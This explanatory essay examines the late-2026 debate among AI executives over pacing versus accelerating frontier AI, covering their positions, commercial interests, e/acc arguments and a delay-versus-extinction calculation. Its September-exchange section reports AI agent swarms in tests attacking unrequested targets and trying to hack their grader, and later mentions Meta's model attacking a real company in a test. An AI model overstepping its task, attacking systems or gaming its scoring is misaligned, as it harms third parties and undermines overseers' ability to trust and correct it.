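# The case for rapid AI deployment and the safety case against it among AI business leaders

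## What are AI business leaders disagreeing about?

The heads of the largest AI companies disagree about how fast their industry should move, and in December 2026 they are debating it in published essays and before Congress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. It outlines a law that would require every leading American developer to slow down. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They want to keep building more capable systems within limits shared by the whole industry. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train and run their models, opposes a general slowdown. "America must win the global AI competition," he told a Senate committee on 3 December in his *Statement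 of Jensen Huang* (2026). None of these executives proposes to stop, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown.

### The terms

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In early December, the newest was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*. Development means building a more capable model, and deployment means putting an existing one to use. Deployment includes internal use, since a company can have a model write code or run experiments well before any customer sees it.

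AI companies' internal use of their models matters because they may be using them to build the next model. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. In the full form, no human takes part. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes a partial form, which he thinks has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He wants speed limits to prevent the full form and accepts that some of the partial form is already under way.

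A pause stops frontier development for a time, while pacing slows it so that safety work keeps up. People easily confuse the two. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026), called this a pause. Amodei calls it a delay, and in the same essay he rejects pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent because Anthropic held back only one stage of work on one model, which is much narrower than the halt Lifland has in mind.

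An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it, and nobody can recall it. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* reports that people can now download versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with the safeguards removed.

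An accelerationist believes companies should develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, with few or no new legal limits. Many people whom others call accelerationists do not call themselves that. A safety-focused person believes AI capabilities should advance no faster than the ability to make systems safe, even at a commercial cost. Several of the best-known executives fit neither description well.

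### Fast or slow at what?

An executive who says AI should go faster or slower may be answering any of four questions: how fast to build more capable models, how fast to release them, who should make those decisions, and whether the rules should bind every developer. The same person can favor speed on one question and caution on another.

Amodei favors slowing down the building of AI and has taken a small step himself. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, he says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. OpenAI's position is less clear. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, includes building an automated AI researcher in the company's first goal but also calls for international safety standards. Altman summarized his own view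 in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), saying that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more".

Both halves could be sincere under the mechanism he and Brockman propose. Developers would track perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. At each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. Between thresholds, a developer could go as fast as it liked. Whether this slows development depends on where the thresholds lie and how strict the tests are, and Altman concedes that the details will matter a lot.

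Anthropic has hardly slowed its releases. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay and that two more models followed on 9 November, shortly before the company's shares began trading. The commentary takes this as a sign that the slowdown costs Anthropic little. That may be right, but it doesn't make Amodei inconsistent, because his argument concerns how fast models grow more capable, and a company can sell its existing models while taking longer over the next. Anthropic has also delayed a release, holding back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report of a September conference, Huang said that a company unsure of its system should fix it before release, but that the industry as a whole should not slow down.

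AI companies mostly set their own pace, and outsiders have little means of checking them. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the pretraining run or will see the real one. The writer still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to admit them, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that their access has so far fallen short of what was promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

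Governments could make these decisions instead of the companies, but they have ambitions of their own. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) points out that the companies know most about their systems and have a commercial interest in how the law treats them, while a government that wants national leadership may itself press for speed. Donald Trump said in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Barack Obama wanted the public to have a part in the decisions, and Kamala Harris asked for federal oversight and international agreements. Huang says the US government sets policy and Nvidia complies, which leaves open what he thinks the policy should be. US policy may also change soon, because Democrats take control of Congress in January, as WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) notes.

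The executives disagree most clearly about whether rules should bind everyone. Amodei wants federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He would let states go further in most areas. Huxiu reports that Altman called it dangerous for a company to slow down only if its competitors do, because safety is each company's own duty. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he has also called for American regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing. Altman's two views are compatible, since a developer can act carefully whatever its rivals do and still want a law. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Huang wants no new law. He thinks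 the market and existing product liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product, are punishment enough.

A leader's view on the pace of AI development is also a poor guide to how strict they would be with a rival country such as China. Amodei, who would slow the American frontier, wants to deny China advanced chips. Huang, who says America must win, wants to sell them to China within national security limits. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Amodei expects sales to boost the Chinese industry instead.

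### The case for speed in six premises

No single executive sets out the whole case for rapid deployment. Pieced together from what its various supporters argue, it has six premises:

1. The benefits of advanced AI are very large.
2. Those benefits depend on speed at the frontier, so that slower development means later or smaller gains.
3. The risks are small, or developers can fix them.
4. Use and market pressure bring faults to light and make companies correct them.
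5. Rivals will not wait, however careful any one company or country chooses to be.
6. Where a mistake does get through, people can repair the damage.

Both sides accept the first premise. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is about as large a benefit as any accelerationist claims. He disagrees with accelerationists about the second premise, because he expects progress to still seem fast even if it is paced, and about the fourth, because he does not think that liability and competition can secure safety by themselves.

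The third premise needs more care than it usually gets, because its "or" joins two different claims. People who think the risks are real but fixable depend on the premises about correction and repair, while people who think the risks are small hardly need them. Supporters of rapid deployment can switch between the two claims during an argument, answering an alarming incident by saying that engineers will fix the fault, and a demand for safeguards by saying that the danger is exaggerated. Each reply may be sound, but they need different evidence to support them.

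How much of the list a person needs depends on what they want to conclude.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Every developer should build and release at full speed, with no new binding law | All six, if the risks are more than trivial |
| Companies should spread existing models widely | Large benefits; risks of those models small or fixable; faults corrected in use; mistakes repairable |
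| No company or country should stop alone | Rivals will not wait, and it matters who is ahead |
| Developers may publish the weights of their strongest models | Large benefits; small risks, or damage that people can repair without a recall |
| The market and product liability are enough | Market pressure corrects faults; mistakes can be repaired |

The first row is demanding because each premise rules out an alternative. Without the second premise, a company could slow frontier development and still collect the benefits from models it already has. Without the fifth, all developers could slow down together without losing their places, so the accelerationist would have to show that the benefits lost in the meantime outweigh the harm avoided. The accelerationist can drop a premise this way only by strengthening another.

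People probably draw more unsupported conclusions from rivalry than from any other premise. If competitors will not wait, one company gains little safety by stopping alone and may lose its influence over how others behave. That is a reason against unilateral restraint, but not against a law that slows all American developers by less than their lead over China. China's behavior without an agreement is also weak evidence of how it would behave under one. Amodei and Lifland both take the rivalry seriously, and they call for legislation and a treaty.

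Relying on liability has a different weakness. Courts award damages after the harm, so the threat of damages deters a company only when money can compensate for the harm and the company can afford to pay. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that AI companies should face regulation as well as liability, and that neither is enough alone.

Opponents of the full conclusion need to refute only one premise, but that alone doesn't justify a pause. For that, they must show that extra time would make AI safer and that other developers would keep to the agreement. People focused on safety disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he regards an international deal as likely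 necessary and Amodei's plan as too little.

### How the argument got here

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, made the first public demand for a halt in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer stopped, and Musk founded an AI company that year.

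Amodei now says the six-month pause made little sense at the time because nobody could have used it well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment (how far they do what their developers intend) was like doing human psychology on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but it overlooks the letter's other purpose. The signatories also wanted to use the six months to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, and they asked for regulators and an auditing system. None of that required more capable models to study, and some of it closely resembles what Amodei wants Congress to enact in 2026.

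The main turns since then:

- June and October 2023: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which treat delay itself as a harm.
- 2025: President Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and Congress considers barring the states from regulating AI without putting a federal law in its place, an attempt that Amodei publicly fought.
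- July 2026: OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attack the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing, OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models at what it calls a "real competitive cost", and Huang's advice, in a Guardian report that Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays, is to "run as fast as you can".
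- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes his outline of a law, and Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed that of people.

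## Who wants speed, who wants a slower pace, and what does each stand to gain?

Most of the industry's leaders publicly took their present positions over five days in September 2026. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned shortly before, saying that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). By the following Wednesday, Altman, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and President Trump had all responded to the essay or to the alarm around it.

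### The September exchange

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He described the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed members for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a far more capable and no better behaved swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This fear depends on the assumption that the agents' behavior will not improve as their capability does.

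Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law.

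Altman agreed with him. Reuters reports that OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators and to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its AI. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) take time and money. Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Hassabis said that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". None of the three commits to a particular speed in these replies, which appear in Huamani's (2026) survey of the industry, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

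The supporters also disagree about who should judge a new model. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can do it. In an interview with the Economist that summer, he suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each model, since they understand the technology and have a motive to find faults. They would also have a motive to exaggerate those faults to delay a rival's launch. Hassabis had already proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. He expects the industry would have to fund it, because testing at this scale needs expensive staff and computing power. Industry funding would solve the shortage of expertise but make the body financially dependent on the companies it tests.

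On Monday 14 September, Trump telephoned Huang while he was on stage at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles event run by venture capitalists, and Huang put the call on speakerphone. "I'm telling you, it's all a hoax," Trump said of the dangers, as Raj (2026) reports in *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. Trump suggested that the alarm served political opponents and China. He also said that "we have to be a little bit careful", though not to the point of stopping an industry. According to The Straits Times, Huang said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

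Huang called Coxon courageous and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously, but he objected to forecasts of catastrophe, which he considers unscientific. One of the researchers who had left Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. It's fair to ask what that estimate is based on, but Huang's own forecast needs support too. Reuters reported that he told CBS News there was no chance of the world ending in 2030.

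The next day Amodei, Huang and Altman spoke at or were headline speakers for Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Amodei compared AI with the car industry, where manufacturers can learn from one another's safety records. He also said that if development froze that day, customers would be using perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the value already available. Huang called safety "job one" but also "an engineering problem", and advised pausing if a product seems unsafe. TechRadar's *We're going through a new industrial revolution* (2026) reports these remarks. El Español's *Cuando Marc encontró a Jensen… y a Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Altman warned of serious incidents and asked for transparency and means of control.

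The host, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, thought each company should choose its own speed. "And then they should be held accountable," he added (CBS News, *Dreamforce 2026 conference kicks off in San Francisco*, 2026). Huang shares that view and wants no new law, so accountability would have to come from existing liability law. That may be less accountability than some of Benioff's listeners imagined.

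Zuckerberg published his own answer on X that week. He rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that customers and liability already push each company to be careful. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, also reports two points on which Zuckerberg is close to Amodei. He endorsed independent evaluators and wanted more of them, and he said that Meta would put most of its computing power into products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". He and Amodei disagree mainly over whether anyone should make companies do these things together.

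| Leader | Position on pace | Main reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the growth of capabilities, with rules for every frontier company | Safety work needs time to keep up | Amodei |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower than possible, but still rapid | Safeguards are worth what they cost | Huamani |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Supports a slowdown; rivals should test each other's models | Rivals have the expertise and the motive | Huamani |
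| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supports Amodei's direction; wants a standards body | The moment is critical, and testing needs expertise | Huamani |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes deliberate pacing, if a few companies do not control it | AI must help people and stay under their control | Huamani |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | New safety laws urgently, with an emergency brake | Safety has fallen behind innovation | Reuters |
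| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company sets its own pace | Customers and liability reward care | Mathur |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Each company sets its own pace, with no new law | The market and existing law are enough | CBS News |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Companies should build as fast as they can | Large benefits; regulation would protect a cartel | His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* |
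| Larry Fink, BlackRock | No moratorium on data centers | It would cause a recession | Reuters |
| Bill Gates, Microsoft co-founder | Names no speed; wants an international body | No government is ready for the changes | Reuters |

Microsoft's leaders don't fit neatly into two camps. Nadella likes the idea of embedded evaluators but wants academics and other countries involved. Smith, the company's president, said that a washing machine faces more safety rules than AI does. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shares Amodei's aim of safe development but accuses Anthropic of making the problem worse by training Claude on material about consciousness and welfare. He argues that people may be unable to control a system that believes it has rights.

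### Positions that moved, and positions that are mixed

Altman has changed his mind in public more often than anyone else in the table. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead. By September 2026 he was asking for national rules again and saying that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

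Political convenience could explain Altman's position in 2025, when his opposition to government approval suited a new administration hostile to regulation. It is a weaker explanation for September 2026, when he endorsed pacing while the President was calling the dangers a hoax. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents is a more obvious cause. But the attack also gave OpenAI a reason to look responsible, so the timing alone can't show whether concern about the dangers or about the company's reputation was the stronger motive.

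Amodei is a less straightforward advocate of restraint than his opponents suggest. In his November essay, he gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers couldn't build AI safely. This makes the third reason more important than the other two, because he would apparently stop even if rivals continued and the benefits were still out of reach. He doesn't say in the essay what evidence would change his mind, so nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to stopping.

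Zuckerberg's two statements are harder to reconcile. In an essay in early August, he wrote that any policy slowing the release of American models, even by a month, could seriously damage the country's lead. In September he cited Meta's decision to hold back its own Muse model for several months as proof of the company's care. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* quotes both statements. He could reconcile them by arguing that a delay at one company leaves the others free to keep America ahead, whereas a policy would hold back all of them. That position is consistent, but it makes national leadership depend on other companies not taking the same care at the same time.

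Gates has moved from optimism about AI in health care to warnings about jobs, attacks and people's dependence on AI companions. He proposes an international organization to manage the technology. This does not place him on either side of the argument about speed, since such an organization could oversee fast or slow development.

### Who gains from speed

Nvidia has the clearest interest in speed. Its shares fell 3.4 percent on the first day of trading after Amodei's September essay, amid what The Straits Times describes as concern about slower spending on AI. The policy Huang argues for therefore suits his shareholders. Investors may have overestimated the threat, though. Pacing would limit how quickly new models improve, but companies would still need chips to run existing models, which Amodei estimates customers have hardly begun to use.

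Wall Street banks have lent heavily to build AI infrastructure, and Reuters points out that a slowdown could leave them with losses on those loans. Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, said that a moratorium on data centers would put the United States into recession because so much of the economy now depends on this spending. Amodei's plan doesn't include a moratorium, so Fink's warning applies to it only if slower progress at the frontier would make companies cancel their building plans.

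The bank chiefs were more guarded. Charles Scharf of Wells Fargo said that the benefits of the investment had so far outweighed the drawbacks, but he compared it with earlier infrastructure booms and pointed to the debt behind it. Jane Fraser of Citigroup saw no slowdown in investment and thought that computing power and energy were still too scarce. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs said that nobody knows how much capital or computing the industry will need as it matures, and took this as a reason to be careful about what his bank finances. All three were discussing returns and credit, so their remarks offer very little evidence about whether frontier models are safe.

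Unlike a bank, which wants its loan repaid, a venture fund depends on a few investments that grow enormously. Funds that back AI start-ups gain from cheap access to strong models, light compliance costs and freedom to challenge the largest companies. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is one of these funds. He argues for speed but also opposes any arrangement that would shelter the biggest developers from competition, so his case can't be dismissed as a case for those developers.

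Some of this money goes into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates). It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and supports candidates who want light national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. This was at most a fifth of Leading the Future's opening commitments, but Anthropic was also paying to shape the rules for its own industry.

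Brockman's policy views are hard to infer from his donations alone. He helped fund the best-known political campaign against strict state regulation of AI, then joined Altman in proposing limits for the whole industry. He may have changed his mind, or he may see no conflict, since a person can oppose separate rules in fifty states and still favor one national limit.

### Who gains from a slower pace

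Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week training delay and his proposals for a law. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Many things can move a share price in a single day, but investors plainly didn't respond to the announcement by selling off the shares.

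Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions readers who took Amodei's September essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chose to take its worries at face value. The suspicion has some basis, because a reputation for safety has commercial value by Amodei's own account. In the strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts people who care about it, and so pushes other companies to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and he says customers sometimes respond in a similar way. The strategy works best when Anthropic leads the market, so Amodei can describe almost any commercial success as a gain for safety. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

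A more serious charge is that slowing down protects the companies already in front. Andreessen made it in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), using a comparison with alcohol prohibition. Baptists supported the ban because they believed that drink was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because it made their trade profitable. He counted chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as bootleggers. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's essay sought "regulatory monopolies" and would keep China out of the governance of AI. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that only the frontier companies can afford the armies of lawyers that regulation would require, so they would write the rules and shut out competitors.

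Whether he is right depends on the rule. The cost of audits, risk assessments and legal advice does not grow in proportion to a company's size, so it burdens the largest companies least. A start-up like Argil, which doesn't train frontier models, would escape rules aimed only at the frontier, but one that hoped to join the frontier would have to comply just as it began to compete. A speed limit, by contrast, holds back whichever company reaches it first and gives the others time to catch up. Altman and Brockman's thresholds would have this effect, so a leader that wanted only to protect its position would do better to ask for expensive paperwork and no thresholds. Amodei asks for both paperwork and limits on speed.

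Coordination can still favor the leader, because if every company slows by the same proportion, their ranking doesn't change. Amodei says that a coordinated strategy would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch them. If so, an agreement to slow down together would hurt least the two companies that have argued for it most. It might also be good policy, since few companies would sign an agreement that made them fall behind.

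### Why motives settle so little

A claim can be true even if the person or company making it stands to profit. Huang would profit from faster spending on AI even if all his arguments were right, and Anthropic might profit from a law that the public badly needs. Le Pogam has a start-up to protect, but he asks a fair question about who would oversee the officials with power to stop a model. The answer depends on the terms of the proposed law, not on his investments.

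A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take their word for something. Anyone can check Fink's claim about recession against public investment figures, but Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research rests largely on what happens inside his and other companies, so it needs outside support. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, much of it with the help of AI. The finding supports Amodei's premise, but it is also uncomfortable for him because it means his own company had been accelerating while he asked the industry to slow down.

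The best evidence of a company's sincerity is a sacrifice that an insincere company would avoid and that outsiders can verify. Anthropic's training delay only partly qualifies. Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei argues, but outsiders cannot easily check the original schedule. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also notes that the company's staff have continued smaller experiments that will recover some of the lost time. On 30 November Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Customers can verify the suspension, and Anthropic, which has new shareholders, gives up sales while it lasts. Outsiders would find it much harder to verify the company's transfer of dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety,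 with more than 100 other employees to follow.

Other companies have offered less that anyone can verify. Meta delayed Muse for months, but only Meta knows how much of the delay was for safety and how much was because the product wasn't ready. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September, and Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. His endorsement has so far involved no visible sacrifice, though releasing models is not the same as developing them faster, and he had not promised to delay any releases.

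A fair test of executives who oppose new rules is whether they accept the discipline they recommend instead. Huang relies on liability, but claims over a harmful model would mostly fall on the companies that built or used it and seldom on the chip supplier. Zuckerberg has more at stake. Punto Informatico reports that in early August Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test by the security firm Irregular. If Meta contested liability for such damage, that would weaken his claim that liability keeps the company careful.

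## Why do accelerationists say that delay does harm?

Marc Andreessen argues for rapid AI deployment mainly because AI could prevent deaths. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, adds an argument from physics that the universe already tends toward growth. Some people hold both views, but the two can conflict, and only the argument about deaths can easily be quantified.

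### The deaths that AI might prevent

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen predicted that AI would greatly expand the supply of new medicines by helping people understand the laws of nature. He also expected it to reduce deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer mistakes under pressure. Four months later, he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder". He seems to stand by this view, since his firm reposted a conversation between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) about the manifesto on 1 January 2026.

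Andreessen bases this accusation on his belief that everything good follows from growth and that technology is its only lasting source, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. If AI follows the same pattern, the public would bear nearly all the loss from a delay, and investors like him very little. But Nordhaus's figure covers only benefits, and a company may also pay for only a small share of the damage it causes.

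Calling delay "murder" overstates the case. Someone who supports a slower pace withholds a possible benefit from unknown people in the hope of saving others, and doesn't intend anyone's death. If failing to save people through faster invention were murder, a venture fund would commit it by backing a video game studio instead of a drug company. But deaths from delay are real even if they aren't murder, and anyone who wants to slow AI down has to count them.

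Fortune (2023) replied by questioning whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI could end. The first reply is somewhat weaker now, because Amodei's proposed limits would apply to frontier models in general, including those that scientists use. The second is harder for Andreessen to answer, because anyone who counts every death from moving too slowly must also count every death from moving too fast. His argument therefore needs a comparison between the two, which the manifesto doesn't make.

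### The argument from thermodynamics

The physics comes from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). Beff Jezos is the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic commentary from Turing Church, reports that Extropic raised $14.1 million.

Jezos and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture more of that energy, and sometimes in ways that copy the arrangement. They infer that the universe strongly favors futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). They treat evolution as one example of this tendency and intelligence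 as a faster one. They call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and they consider capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources to where they are useful. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help this process along.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because nature's tendency toward an outcome is no evidence that the outcome is good, as Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" suggests. Epidemics also spread by a well-understood natural tendency. A reader replying to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger organisms. Verdon could answer that he values a growing civilization for its own sake and that physics only explains how to get one. That would fix the logic, but his case would then depend on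 the value of growth rather than on thermodynamics.

Thermodynamics doesn't set a speed either. It determines which changes can happen by themselves, but not how long they take. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, yet diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Even if the universe did favor intelligence, that would be no reason to build more of it in 2027 rather than 2047.

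Jezos and bayeslord make a better argument in the same notes, one that does not assume the universe has a purpose. They believe that regulators cannot see enough of a complex economy to steer it, and that rules remove the variety from which better solutions emerge. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Andreessen makes a similar case, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that people close to the customer have the useful knowledge. These arguments are a serious reason to let many people try many uses of AI. But trial and error works only if society survives the errors. Fitness in Fisher's theorem also means success at reproducing, and an AI product can likewise spread because it is profitable or persuasive without being good for anyone.

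The two arguments for speed differ on what should happen to people. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move to other materials to reach the stars. By their standard, it would apparently be a success if AI replaced humanity and went on to capture the energy of other solar systems. Andreessen writes that "all the machines work for us", so by his standard the same future would be a disaster. People who want faster AI because it will save lives therefore have reason to be wary of the thermodynamic argument.

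### A year of delay in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the argument about deaths requires. It is original arithmetic on round figures and not a published estimate.

About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, or roughly 62 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the equivalent figure of 170,000 deaths a day in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths and that slowing its development postpones this benefit by one year. The delay would then lead to about 6 million deaths, or 0.075 percent of the population. Human extinction would kill everyone, so if the delay also cuts the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300, it prevents as many deaths on average as it causes. For any one-year delay, the break-even reduction in extinction risk equals the annual death rate multiplied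 by the share of deaths that AI would prevent.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk, counting lives | Break-even cut, counting life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.0075 points | 0.002 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 points | 0.019 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.375 points | 0.094 points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.19 points |

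The last column adjusts for age, since most people who die are old. It assumes that a person whom AI saves lives another 10 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Extinction then takes away four times as many years per death, so a delay has to remove only a quarter as much risk. If AI also reverses aging, the column that counts lives would apply again, because each person AI saves would gain as many years as each person would lose to extinction.

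This estimate gives both sides some support. Six million deaths a year would be an enormous loss, and a government that caused them through carelessness would deserve Andreessen's anger. On the same assumptions, even a six-week delay across the whole industry would lead to about 700,000 deaths (Anthropic's delay covers only one company's next model). Still, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay is small by the standards of people who fear AI. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, the delay would need to remove less than a hundredth of that risk. At 0.1 percent, it would need to remove three quarters, and below 0.075 percent, even removing all of the risk would not justify a year's delay.

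The calculation leaves out both the pain and poverty that a delay would prolong and the accidents short of extinction that it might prevent. Its assumptions about timing probably favor accelerationists, since no measured benefit of AI so far comes near preventing a tenth of all deaths, and slower frontier development would not postpone every cure by a full year.

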